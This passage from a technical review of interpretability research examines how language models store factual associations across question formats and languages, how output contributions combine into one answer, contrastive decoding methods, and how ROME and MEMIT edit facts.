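where $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the first step at which the fact is retrievable in any other format, and $E(t)$ is the step at which the model can handle format $t$ at all. Suppose that a model can complete the sentence about France by step 80,000 and can handle multiple choice from step 99,000. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000.

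### Retrieval during training

The researchers checked this on 105 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-3-7B, using 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They tested the facts in six formats: sentence completion, fill in the blank, open questions, multiple choice, questions that ask for the wrong one of two options, and true or false. They counted a fact as retrievable if the probability of the right answer, rescaled so that guessing scores 0, averaged more than 0.6 over ten wordings. They counted the model as able to handle a format once it could retrieve a quarter of the facts in that format.

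Of the 1,380 pairs of fact and format, 1,031 were suitable for testing the prediction. The others included cases where the fact had first appeared in that format, or where the model had since lost it everywhere else. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the testable pairs, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. With a threshold of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, the smaller model's failure rate stayed near half, but the larger model's fell to 33.5% at the stricter threshold.

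A single store could produce many of these failures if the model learns facts gradually. A weak link between France and Paris may be enough to pick Paris from four cities but too weak to produce the name without options. The results partly fit this explanation. Leaving out true-or-false questions, when the model could already answer a question about a fact in one of the two multiple-choice formats, the fact was available on time in a second format in only 3–42% of cases, depending on the second format. The range was 40–90% when the model could already produce the answer itself.

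But gradual learning doesn't explain everything. Sentence completion seems to be the most demanding format, yet even facts that the model could retrieve by completing a sentence were late in other formats in 6–38% of cases. Some of these delays may have occurred because a model that retrieves only a quarter of the facts in a format is still poor at that format.

The team also ran a statistical test that splits the log-probability of the right answer to fact $f$ in format $t$ into an overall average $m$ and four other parts:

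$$\log P = m + a_f + b_t + c_{ft} + \text{variation between wordings}$$

With a single store, they argue, a fact's difficulty $a_f$ and a format's difficulty $b_t$ should add up, and the interaction $c_{ft}$ should be zero. The interaction differed significantly from zero at every checkpoint and explained 23% of the variance in the final model. Facts explained 35%, formats 3%, and differences between wordings the rest.

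An interaction can also arise without separate storage. If the model's confidence is near its maximum on every multiple-choice question but not on every open one, a fact's difficulty will matter more in open questions. The simple sum then fails even if both formats use the same weights.

Training curves also can't show which weights a model uses, and these may change during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed an earlier OLMo-7B through 40 checkpoints. The number of attention heads that contributed only to particular answers grew from 11 to 99, and the heads in this role changed more than those in any other role. Researchers have to intervene on a finished model's weights to find out which ones it uses.

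### Masks for one fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues did this by adapting a method from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023). The method learns a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some parts of the network and removes others. Bayazit and colleagues trained masks to remove small groups of facts, such as that a café is a restaurant, while preserving other facts and the model's ability to predict ordinary text. They called the removed weights a knowledge-critical subnetwork.

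In the smallest GPT-2, these subnetworks made up about 1.4% of the MLP and attention weights in the model's upper half. Removing them raised perplexity on the chosen facts from 162 to about 750 (perplexity is higher when the model gives the right word a lower probability). Removing the same number of random weights raised it by only 24. Perplexity on other facts hardly changed. Removing the subnetworks also lowered accuracy on a test of commonsense questions. When the team retrained only a small output layer, accuracy on the questions that needed the removed facts was 23%, compared with 37% for the intact model and 20% for guessing. Retraining the whole model reduced the loss in accuracy to under 4 points.

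Elhelo and colleagues trained a separate mask for each combination of fact and format, choosing among MLP neurons and attention heads. The training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

The first three terms turn the tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity into goals for the search:

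- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}}$ is small if removing the chosen components lowers the probability of the right answer to chance level. This is 0 when the model has to produce the answer, 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for two. When there are options, a further term pushes the model towards a wrong one, so that the mask doesn't just stop it from answering.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}}$ is small if patching restores the answer's usual probability.
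- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}}$ penalizes side effects of either step on other facts or formats.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$ penalizes the number of components chosen.

They used only facts that the model already answered questions about well in every format, and tested the masks on wordings and facts left out of the training.

The main example is OLMo-2-7B on official languages. Removing a mask's components reduced accuracy on the targeted combination of fact and format by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Patching recovered 69–102% of the accuracy that the model lost without the subject's name. The pattern was similar in two other models across all five kinds of fact. In Gemma-2-27B, which was tested on two kinds, accuracy fell by 10–93% on the targeted combinations and changed by at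 most 2% on the others.

The search for each mask excluded components used by earlier masks for the same fact, so the masks could not overlap. When the researchers lifted this rule, the masks still shared only about 5% of their neurons on average, though this was more than the 0.4% expected by chance.

The team summarized how cleanly a mask isolates its target in an entanglement score:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(f,t) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[(1-\Delta_{\text{target}}) + \Delta_{\text{other facts}} + \Delta_{\text{other formats}}\right]$$

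Here $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the relative drop in accuracy on the target, and the other two terms are the average changes elsewhere. A mask that causes an 80% drop on its target and 3% changes elsewhere scores about 0.09. The table shows the average scores of three models next to the training results for OLMo-3-7B.

| Format | Facts retrievable on time in training | Entanglement score |
|---|---|---|
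| Sentence completion | 31.9% | not tested |
| Fill in the blank | 47.4% | 0.13 |
| Open question | 49.7% | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice | 72.3% | 0.15 |
| Pick the wrong option | 41.9% | 0.24 |
| True or false | 65.3% | 0.25 |

The average score was 0.21 for formats in which the model chooses among options and 0.11 for formats in which it produces the answer. Because the search penalizes damage elsewhere, a high score may mainly mean that the search could not remove the answer without causing such damage. Choosing an option therefore seems to depend more on weights that other formats also use.

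The lowest average, 0.08, was for two-hop questions in which the fact was the second step, such as the capital of the country that contains a given landmark. Removing these masks left the model largely able to answer direct questions about the capital. The researchers also trained the masks to spare other questions about the landmark's country, so removing them should not simply stop the model from identifying the country. This result fits the argument that a model needs some facts at two depths, and it concerns facts learned in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. But the model may have learned a direct link from some landmarks to the capital. The researchers also could not run the sufficiency test on these questions, because the country's name does not appear in them.

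### Whether the masks isolate a stored fact

The masks might have picked out weights that handle a question format rather than a fact. Elhelo and colleagues use the specificity results to argue against this. Removing weights that only handle open questions should damage answers to every open question, and removing a shared store should damage recall of the fact in every format. Neither happened, so the chosen components must matter for a particular fact in a particular format.

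That rules out a mask made up only of general format weights, but not one made up of weights that serve a particular answer in a particular format. Suppose a shared store links France to Paris, and other weights turn this result into the word "Paris" when the question is open. No two countries share a capital, so removing those other weights would affect only France among questions about capitals. Those weights would also pass the sufficiency test, since their outputs already reflect the shared store.

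Elhelo and colleagues argue that the distinction between storing and reading out a fact does not affect their conclusion, because weights this selective already encode which fact they are used for. The distinction does affect the number of copies, because in this example the model stores the link from France to Paris only once. A useful check would be to remove the mask and ask another open question with the answer "Paris", such as where the Eiffel Tower is.

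A mask could also combine general weights of both kinds. Suppose, as in the earlier toy example, that the model gives an answer if its score is more than 3, and that every answer starts with a score of 4. A mask removes some weights that add 0.75 to every answer to an open question, and others that add 0.75 to "Paris" in every format. The score for the open question about France falls to 2.5, so the model fails to answer it, while every other score stays at 3.25 or above. The mask would look perfectly specific if we measured only accuracy, although none of its weights is specific to that combination of fact and format. Measuring changes in the logits as well would help to detect such cases.

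The search is also designed to avoid weights that formats share, because removing them would harm performance on other formats. It can therefore find weights that matter for one format, but it can't show that the formats share no essential weights.

The small overlap between masks also doesn't show that each format has its own store. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated their search for the same facts from different random starting points, the sets of weights they found overlapped by only 3–4%. Removing three sets together raised perplexity on the facts more than five times as much as removing one, though it also did more damage to other facts. So each search had missed some of the weights that supported the facts.

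Their masks over whole neurons, which are closer to those of Elhelo and colleagues, overlapped by 34–44%. This is much more than the 5% overlap between formats, and the difference favours task-specific storage. But the neuron masks were less specific and came from a much smaller model, so the comparison is rough. Training several masks for the same fact in the same format would give a better baseline.

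Other studies also found several sets of components behind one behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for every candidate circuit to be listed, and found several that could reproduce the same behaviour. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of 12 chosen neurons on two-hop questions in three small language models. Changing all 12 made the model prefer a wrong answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets that shared no neurons could each do the same.

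Yavuz also shows why specificity tests are useful. Switching off 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced the correct option's lead by 27% on questions about capitals, while switching off random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' outputs with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, so they carried no detectable information about the particular country. Switching them off reduced the lead nearly as much on new questions, so they would have failed the tests that Elhelo and colleagues used.

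Elhelo and colleagues distinguish task-specific storage from interchangeable copies. Their results show that storage depends at least partly on the format, but not how many sets of weights support a fact within one format. A single mask can draw on the whole model, so it could contain two copies of the fact. To check whether another set of weights also works, they suggest repeating the search without the components it has already found. Masks for two formats may use different neurons in the same layers, so task-specific storage doesn't have to mean storage in different layers.

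### What written reasoning can recover

If each question format has its own weights, a model that loses the weights for one format might still reach the fact through those for another by reasoning in writing first. To test this, Elhelo and colleagues removed the same components again but let the model write up to 200 tokens before answering.

In Gemma-2-9B, for facts about which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own components reduced the accuracy of direct answers by 20–72% and of answers after written reasoning by 12–30%. The researchers then removed another format's components, choosing for each fact the format whose removal lowered accuracy the most. Direct answers lost at most 8%, but answers after reasoning lost 11–31%. They conclude that reasoning uses the weights of several formats. This is plausible, since a model that reasons about a multiple-choice question will often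 write out the fact as a sentence.

The recovery alone would be weak evidence for this, because reasoning also helps models recall simple facts for other reasons. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was still higher than with no reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, so extra computation helps even when the text has no content. They also found that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. With reasoning switched off, the model regained most of the benefit when they gave it a list of facts from its own reasoning that didn't state the answer.

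The greater harm from removing other formats' components is harder to explain in these ways, but it may partly result from the method. Removal has more chances to cause an error in a long text than in a one-word answer, and choosing the most harmful format for each fact favours large drops.

Most of what reasoning recovers seems to be stored knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning let models trained to reason recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

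### Storage across languages

The same issue arises with questions in different languages. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, edited a fact in one language and checked whether the new answer appeared in others, using 13 languages and models with about 7 billion parameters. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, a fact known in one language was also known in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but edits carried over in only 8.4% of cases. Edits spread most between languages that share a script. The same answer in two languages is therefore weak evidence of shared storage, although the spread of an edit is also an indirect measure.

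A model can store a fact separately for two languages just because the languages use different tokens. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text that included invented facts. In a small English–Arabic model, seeing a fact in one language improved recall in the second language only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the second language. They then trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token IDs, and found no transfer between the copies. When matching tokens shared half of their starting vectors, transfer rose to 82.7%. Different tokens can't explain the results of Elhelo and colleagues, because "France" has the same token in every question format.

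Facts also transfer poorly when a model learns a second language later. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, continued training an English model on Persian text from which they had removed every sentence about the test subjects. Most of the facts the model knew in English remained unavailable in Persian.

The training data may determine which kind of storage develops. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers on artificial languages. The models developed separate representations when the languages were easy to tell apart and the language helped to predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities. Otherwise the representations merged, and facts transferred between languages. Question formats are also easy to tell apart, but nobody has tested whether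 models store facts separately by format for the same reason.

Research on larger, fully trained models gives more support to a shared store. Bandarkar and colleagues assume that facts are mostly independent of language and that failures come from differences in how the model accesses them. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports that in BLOOM and Llama 2, the English answer and its translation rise together in the middle layers, and the model shifts to the target language only later. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) finds that the representations of subject and relation work across languages, while the extraction step is specific to each language. Question formats could work the same way, with one link from France to Paris and a different extraction step for each format.

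## How the output step settles on one answer

The model has to output one next token, no matter where or how many times it stores the link between Merkel and German. It does this through three separate operations, none of which compares whole facts. People often merge these operations and describe them as selecting the most relevant stored fact.

What a component retrieves depends on the query, meaning the vector that reaches it. If that vector matches two of an MLP's keys, the MLP's output includes both of their values. In attention, a head's weights must add up to 1, so positions in the prompt, rather than stored facts, compete for weight.

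The contributions then add up. If $o_c$ is the vector that component $c$ adds at the final position, and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$, the token's logit is

$$z_t = \sum_c u_t \cdot o_c$$

apart from the final normalisation. One component may raise "Paris" because the prompt asks for a capital, and another because it mentions the Eiffel Tower. Both contributions go into the same score, which keeps no record of where they came from.

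Finally, a decoding rule picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Both methods choose among tokens rather than among facts.

### Adding up the candidates

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, analyzed the contributions in Pythia-2.8B, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each prompt, they defined a set $S$ of words for the subject's attributes, such as "Rome" and "Italy", and a set $R$ of possible answers for the relation, such as "Italy" and "Spain". The right answer, here "Italy", belongs to both sets.

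They split each attention head's effect on the logits according to the words it came from. Subject heads get their effect almost entirely from the subject (on average, more than ten times as much as from the relation) and raise words in $S$ whatever the question is. For example, one such head still raises "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads do the reverse, raising many countries or many sports almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation, and they raise the right answer more than its rivals. The MLPs at the final position, taken together, raise many words in $R$ without favouring the right one.

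A small example with invented logits shows how these contributions can make "German" the answer to the Merkel prompt. "Berlin" is connected with Merkel but isn't a language, and "French" is a language with no special connection to Merkel.

| Contribution | German | Berlin | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLPs | 1 | 0 | 2 |
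| **Total** | **8** | **5** | **6** |
| Total without subject heads | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total without relation heads | 6 | 5 | 3 |

"German" gets the highest total score, although the subject heads add the most to "Berlin" and the relation heads and MLPs add the most to "French". If these three were the only possible tokens, "German" would have a probability of 84%. Sampling would still produce "French" about 11% of the time, with no change in what the model has stored.

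Without the subject heads, the model answers "French", but only because that is a common answer to questions about languages. This doesn't show that the model also stores the false fact that Merkel's mother tongue is French. The model still answers "German" without the relation heads, which isn't evidence of a second copy because those heads never held anything about Merkel.

Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive only if its contributions differ in kind, so copies of the same contribution do not qualify. They illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. The score is positive only for multiples of 6, although neither circuit contains a list of them. Similarly, part of the support for "German" can come from weights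 that encode only which words are languages.

The evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, and the researchers counted a prompt as correct if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the four groups may be less distinct in current models than in Pythia.

### How the relation steers retrieval

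"Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is" need different answers, but the model's vectors at "Mozart's" are identical in both because the relation ("mother" or "father") comes later. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) compared the logits of such rival answers in Llama 2 7B. The vectors distinguished the right answer from its rival only at the relation word and the final position, in deeper layers. So the early layers can supply both "Maria" and "Leopold", and the relation determines which one the later layers strengthen.

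*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran causal tracing with noise on the relation words instead of the subject to find where the relation has its effect. Restoring MLP or attention outputs made a clear difference only at the last relation token. At that token in GPT-2 XL, the share of relation-related words among the top 50 tokens rose until about layer 36 of 48. Blocking the MLPs reduced this share much more than blocking attention did. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern, but the effects were far smaller.

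In these prompts, the last relation token was also the last token of the prompt, so the results don't show which role matters. Nief and colleagues separated the two roles for newly learned facts by writing questions that end in neither a relation word nor its preposition. The model still retrieved the answer at the final token.

The relation also changes which heads read from the subject. Niwa and colleagues swapped either the relation or the year in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In every layer of all four models, swapping the relation shifted attention to the subject between heads more than swapping the year did. They then removed only the information that the 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation carried from the end of the subject's name to the final position. The right answer was no longer the top prediction in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% when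 they did the same to random heads with similar contributions.

Steering can go wrong when a question contains two relations. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions of the form "Mozart's mother's spouse is" and compared its scores for three people. The right answer (Leopold in this example) scored highest in 52.3% of cases, the intermediate person (Maria) in 42.4%, and the subject's own spouse or equivalent (Constanze) in 5.3%.

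The upper layers at "mother" hold "Maria", just as they do in the one-hop question. If late attention copies that vector to the final position, the copy helps the remaining layers produce "Leopold" but raises the score of "Maria" even more. A model can therefore retrieve the right answer and still give the wrong one, which is another reason not to treat a failed two-hop question as proof that a late copy is missing.

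### Memory against the prompt

A prompt can also supply a rival answer directly. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) put a false statement before each of 10,000 facts that GPT-2 small completes correctly, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model then scored the false answer (here "Google") higher than the true one ("Apple") in 96% of cases.

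Attention contributed more than the MLPs to this result. Heads in the middle and upper layers copied the false answer to the final position, while two heads in the last two layers counteracted it. These two heads accounted for about 70% of all the contributions that raised the true answer's score relative to the false one's. They attended to "Google", not to "iPhone", and mainly lowered the score of "Google". If "Google" scores 9 and "Apple" scores 7, subtracting 3 from "Google" puts "Apple" ahead, even though the model has retrieved nothing more about the iPhone.

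Removing both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised that share to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%. The fact was therefore still available in many cases where the model had followed the prompt.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can favour either the model's memory or the prompt, depending on the context. They took the four heads in Gemma 2B whose removal most favoured the prompt's answer after a one-sentence false statement. When a longer, coherent passage supported the false answer, removing two of these heads favoured the answer from memory instead.

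The effects of removing several heads were also not additive. When the model was given a coherent false passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 3%. Removing the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and removing three heads raised it to 24%, but removing ten raised it to only 14%. As with self-repair, each removal also changes what later components add.

The outcome also depends heavily on wording. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models relied more on memory overall, though model families differed widely. Changing only the form of the question shifted the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting about 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false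 statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. The same text had the opposite effect in several other models.

Well-known facts, which a model has seen more often, resisted false statements better in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found a more consistent relationship in cases where the remembered answer and its rival are both candidates, for example because the model has already committed to its own answer. In these cases, each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered the odds of following the prompt by 31–40%, and all five models showed the effect. A model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on how firmly it has learned the fact, but is a poor measure of this.

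### Two versions in the weights

Training data can contain contradictions, so a model may learn two objects for the same subject and relation. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou studied this in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) by writing biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. The researchers trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on the full set, and a "clean" version of each on a set with the contradictions removed.

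In GPT-2 XL, the logit lens showed both the clean and conflicted versions becoming steadily more confident through the middle layers. From layer 40 of 48, the clean version kept converging on a single answer while the conflicted version became less certain. In the other three models, the two versions also diverged only near the last layer.

The team then copied attention outputs at the last word from the clean model into the conflicted one, to switch its answer from the second biography's to the first's. The best single layer was always among the last few, and it changed the answer for 21–67% of the invented people, depending on the model. For real subjects from a dataset of changing and disputed facts, the best layer succeeded in only 14–43% of cases. Strengthening the attention heads that most supported the desired answer worked better, succeeding in 84–99% of cases for invented people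 and 48–78% for real subjects.

These results show that the two answers compete at the output, but they don't show where the model stores either one. Attention at the last word can carry information that much earlier layers retrieved at the person's name, and the study did not intervene on MLPs. The same early MLP could store both universities as values, and the competition between them could still become visible only in layer 40.

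The researchers also looked for a common set of heads that handles such conflicts. They simultaneously patched the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. This changed 5–52% of answers about invented people and 3–29% of those about real subjects. The high figure, for Qwen3-4B, suggests that the cases share some heads, but Pham and colleagues found no universal circuit for resolving conflicts. They propose that a separate circuit retrieves each version, and that the circuit the prompt activates more strongly determines the answer.

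Greedy decoding compares the summed support for each version and always picks the one with more. The study doesn't explain why one version has more support for a particular person. The conflicted models gave the second biography's answer for about half of the 1,000 people, so neither set of biographies had a general advantage. Small differences in wording or training might decide individual cases. An edit could also change which version has more support if it made later heads attend more to the edited subject.

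Facts that change over time are an easier case, because the prompt can state which version applies. When Niwa and colleagues patched the vector at the end of "Ronaldo" from a 2010 prompt into a 2020 prompt, the logit of the 2010 club rose and that of the 2020 club fell. The logits of clubs from other years hardly changed. An average "2010" adjustment taken from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the model had combined the year with information about this player.

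The year's direct route to the final position had almost no effect unless the MLPs there could respond to it, so these MLPs do more than the ones in Pythia, which mostly raised the scores of every possible answer. The subject's vector accounted for 64–75% of the two routes' combined effect for the positions people held, but only 20–46% for the teams they played for. So even when a model holds several objects for the same subject and relation, it doesn't choose between them in a single place.

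### Comparing early and late predictions

Some decoding methods change the last operation by using the logit lens. The best known is *DoLa* (2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers". It compares the prediction after the final layer $L$ with the prediction from an earlier layer $l$, and scores each token by

$$F(t) = \log q_L(t) - \log q_l(t)$$

where $q_L(t)$ and $q_l(t)$ are the token's probabilities at those layers. Suppose that "French" rises from 30% in the early layer to 45% at the end, and "German" from 5% to 40%. Ordinary greedy decoding gives "French". DoLa gives "German", whose probability has grown eightfold rather than by half.

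The method favors tokens whose probability grows most between an early layer and the final one, so a token that rises from 0.001% to 0.1% could score highly while remaining unlikely. To prevent this, it considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one. For each new token, it picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, from a range that researchers set using validation data.

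According to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), DoLa relies on the idea that factual knowledge is localized in specific layers. If facts enter late, contrasting later layers with earlier ones should favour those facts over words that were likely from the start. But DoLa uses only the position that predicts the next token. In the three-stage account, that position receives the attribute late even if early layers store it.

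The results are mixed too. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On the version with one correct option, DoLa raised accuracy from 25.3% to 34.6% for the original LLaMA-7B, and by 4–5 points for Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. On a test of factual continuations of Wikipedia text, it lowered the accuracy of LLaMA-65B from 72.1% to 70.4%.

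*Steering off Course* (2025) found no significant improvement on most measures for most models outside the Llama 1 family. It also found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low until they rose sharply at the same layer. This contradicts the idea that a wrong answer appears early and the right one later overtakes it.

The layers that work best for contrast are a poor guide to where facts are. For LLaMA-7B, the upper half of the network worked best in validation on TruthfulQA, and the lower half worked best on the Wikipedia test. Within the upper half, DoLa chose layer 16, the lowest one available, more than 80% of the time. Sakai and colleagues' variant picks the layer whose attention is concentrated on the fewest words. It mostly used layers 22–30 and did better than DoLa on questions with several correct options (62.8% against 56.5%). Contrasts with very different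 layers can therefore help, which would be odd if the method worked by finding the layer where a fact enters.

In a newer model, the early prediction may contain almost no information. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of DoLa's early predictions in Llama 3.1 8B. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across tokens. It averaged 11.75, close to the maximum of 11.76 for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's top 25 tokens was also in the final layer's top 25. Subtracting a perfectly even prediction would change every token's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

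PruneCD therefore contrasts the full model with a copy that skips several layers but still runs the last ones. To choose which layers to skip, the researchers remove one at a time and find those whose removal lowers accuracy on TruthfulQA most, which they describe as a search for factual layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised accuracy on single-answer TruthfulQA questions from 38.6% to 42.8%, but on TriviaQA, a more direct test of recall, only from 67.0% to 67.5%. It also raised accuracy on school maths problems from 77.2% to 81.4%, so the chosen layers evidently matter for more than facts and would fail a specificity test.

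Other successors use more than two layers. *DeLTa* (2025) predicts the next token from the trajectory of the logits across layers. Such methods need the layers to contain a usable signal for the right answer, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) suggests that this signal is often missing for rare facts. It tested 24 settings of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. Among settings that preserved at least 97% of the correct answers, the best corrected only two to four more answers than it spoiled. In one Qwen model, subtracting the prediction of layer 35 preserved just 1% of the correct answers. The paper attributes the failures to middle layers not favouring the right answer for rare facts, so that the contrast amplifies mostly noise.

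## Why edits succeed away from where a fact appears to be stored

Locate-and-edit methods change a model's answer by rewriting MLP weights in one or a few layers. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. They used tracing to choose which layer to edit, and took the success of the edits as evidence that MLPs around that layer store facts. But edits also work in layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact. It is also unclear why changing one layer should be enough if a model needs several layers to recall a fact, or has several routes to it.

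### How ROME rewrites a fact

Suppose someone wants a model to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "French". ROME changes one matrix, $W$, the second matrix of the MLP in a chosen layer. It treats the whole matrix as a memory, in which a key is the full list of coefficients that the MLP multiplies by $W$, rather than a single neuron's row.

1. **Find the key.** ROME runs the model on "Angela Merkel" after 50 short random texts, records the coefficients at the last token of the name, and averages them. The result, $k_*$, represents Merkel whatever comes before the name.
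2. **Find the value.** ROME searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "French" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The weights stay fixed during this search. A second goal is to keep the predictions for "Angela Merkel is a" close to what they were, so that the model does not lose track of who Merkel is.
3. **Insert the pair.** ROME changes $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ while disturbing the output for other keys as little as possible.

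The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between ROME's target output and the current output. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary, and ROME uses it to direct the change away from directions that many keys share. The change has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

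In a two-dimensional example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, so that it drops out of the formula. The first number in the MLP's output supports "German" and the second supports "French". Merkel's key is $(1, 0)$, the current output is $(4, 0)$, and step 2 has found the value $(0, 6)$. The gap is $(-4, 6)$, so

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-4\\6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\6&4\end{pmatrix}$$

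Merkel's key now gives $(0, 6)$. A person with the key $(0, 1)$ still gets $(0, 4)$. But a German speaker with the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ receives 80% of the change, which moves their output from $(3.2, 2.4)$ to $(0, 7.2)$, so the model now wrongly answers "French" for them too.

Researchers therefore test edits on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects. In 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer almost always became more probable than the old one on the original prompt, and did so on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the right answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases after editing, compared with 78.1% before.

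These steps do not require $W$ to have held the link between Merkel and German. Suppose another layer supplies the 4 for "German" and this layer's output for Merkel is $(0, 0)$. The other layers keep running during step 2, so the search will find a value that outweighs their contribution. With $(0, 6)$, the total is $(4, 6)$ and "French" has the higher score. To reverse a difference of 4, an edit has to shift it by more than 4 in whichever layer it changes, so in this simple case the layer that supplied "German" is no better a place to edit than any other.

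### How MEMIT spreads the change

ROME edits one fact at a time, and repeated edits damage the model. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, GPT-J gave the new answer only 21.0% of the time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and divides the change among several layers. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3–8, where tracing suggested that MLPs matter for recall.

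For each fact, MEMIT first finds a target vector $z$ that gives the new answer when it replaces the vector at the end of the subject's name after the last of these layers, $L$. It then edits the layers in ascending order. If $h^L$ is the current vector after layer $L$, the MLP in layer $l$ has to add

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

MEMIT assigns layer 3 a sixth of the gap. Editing that layer affects every layer above it, so MEMIT runs the model again before assigning layer 4 a fifth of what remains. This continues up to layer 8, which is assigned all that is left. If the gap starts at 6 and every change reaches layer 8 intact, each of the six layers supplies 1.

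MEMIT gives each layer it edits a weak version of the same signal rather than a different piece of the fact, regardless of how the model stored the old fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that the direction of the change depends on the fact and the language but not on the layer.

To insert a batch of facts into one layer, MEMIT collects their keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the changes it wants as the columns of $R$. It then adds

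$$\Delta = RK^{\top}\left(C_0 + KK^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

to the layer's matrix. Here $C_0$ stands for the keys already in use. Unlike ROME, this formula does not force an exact match for any fact. It minimizes the total squared error over old and new associations, which matters when thousands of new keys overlap. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the question was rephrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed (26.6%, compared with 27.0% before).

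### The mismatch with tracing

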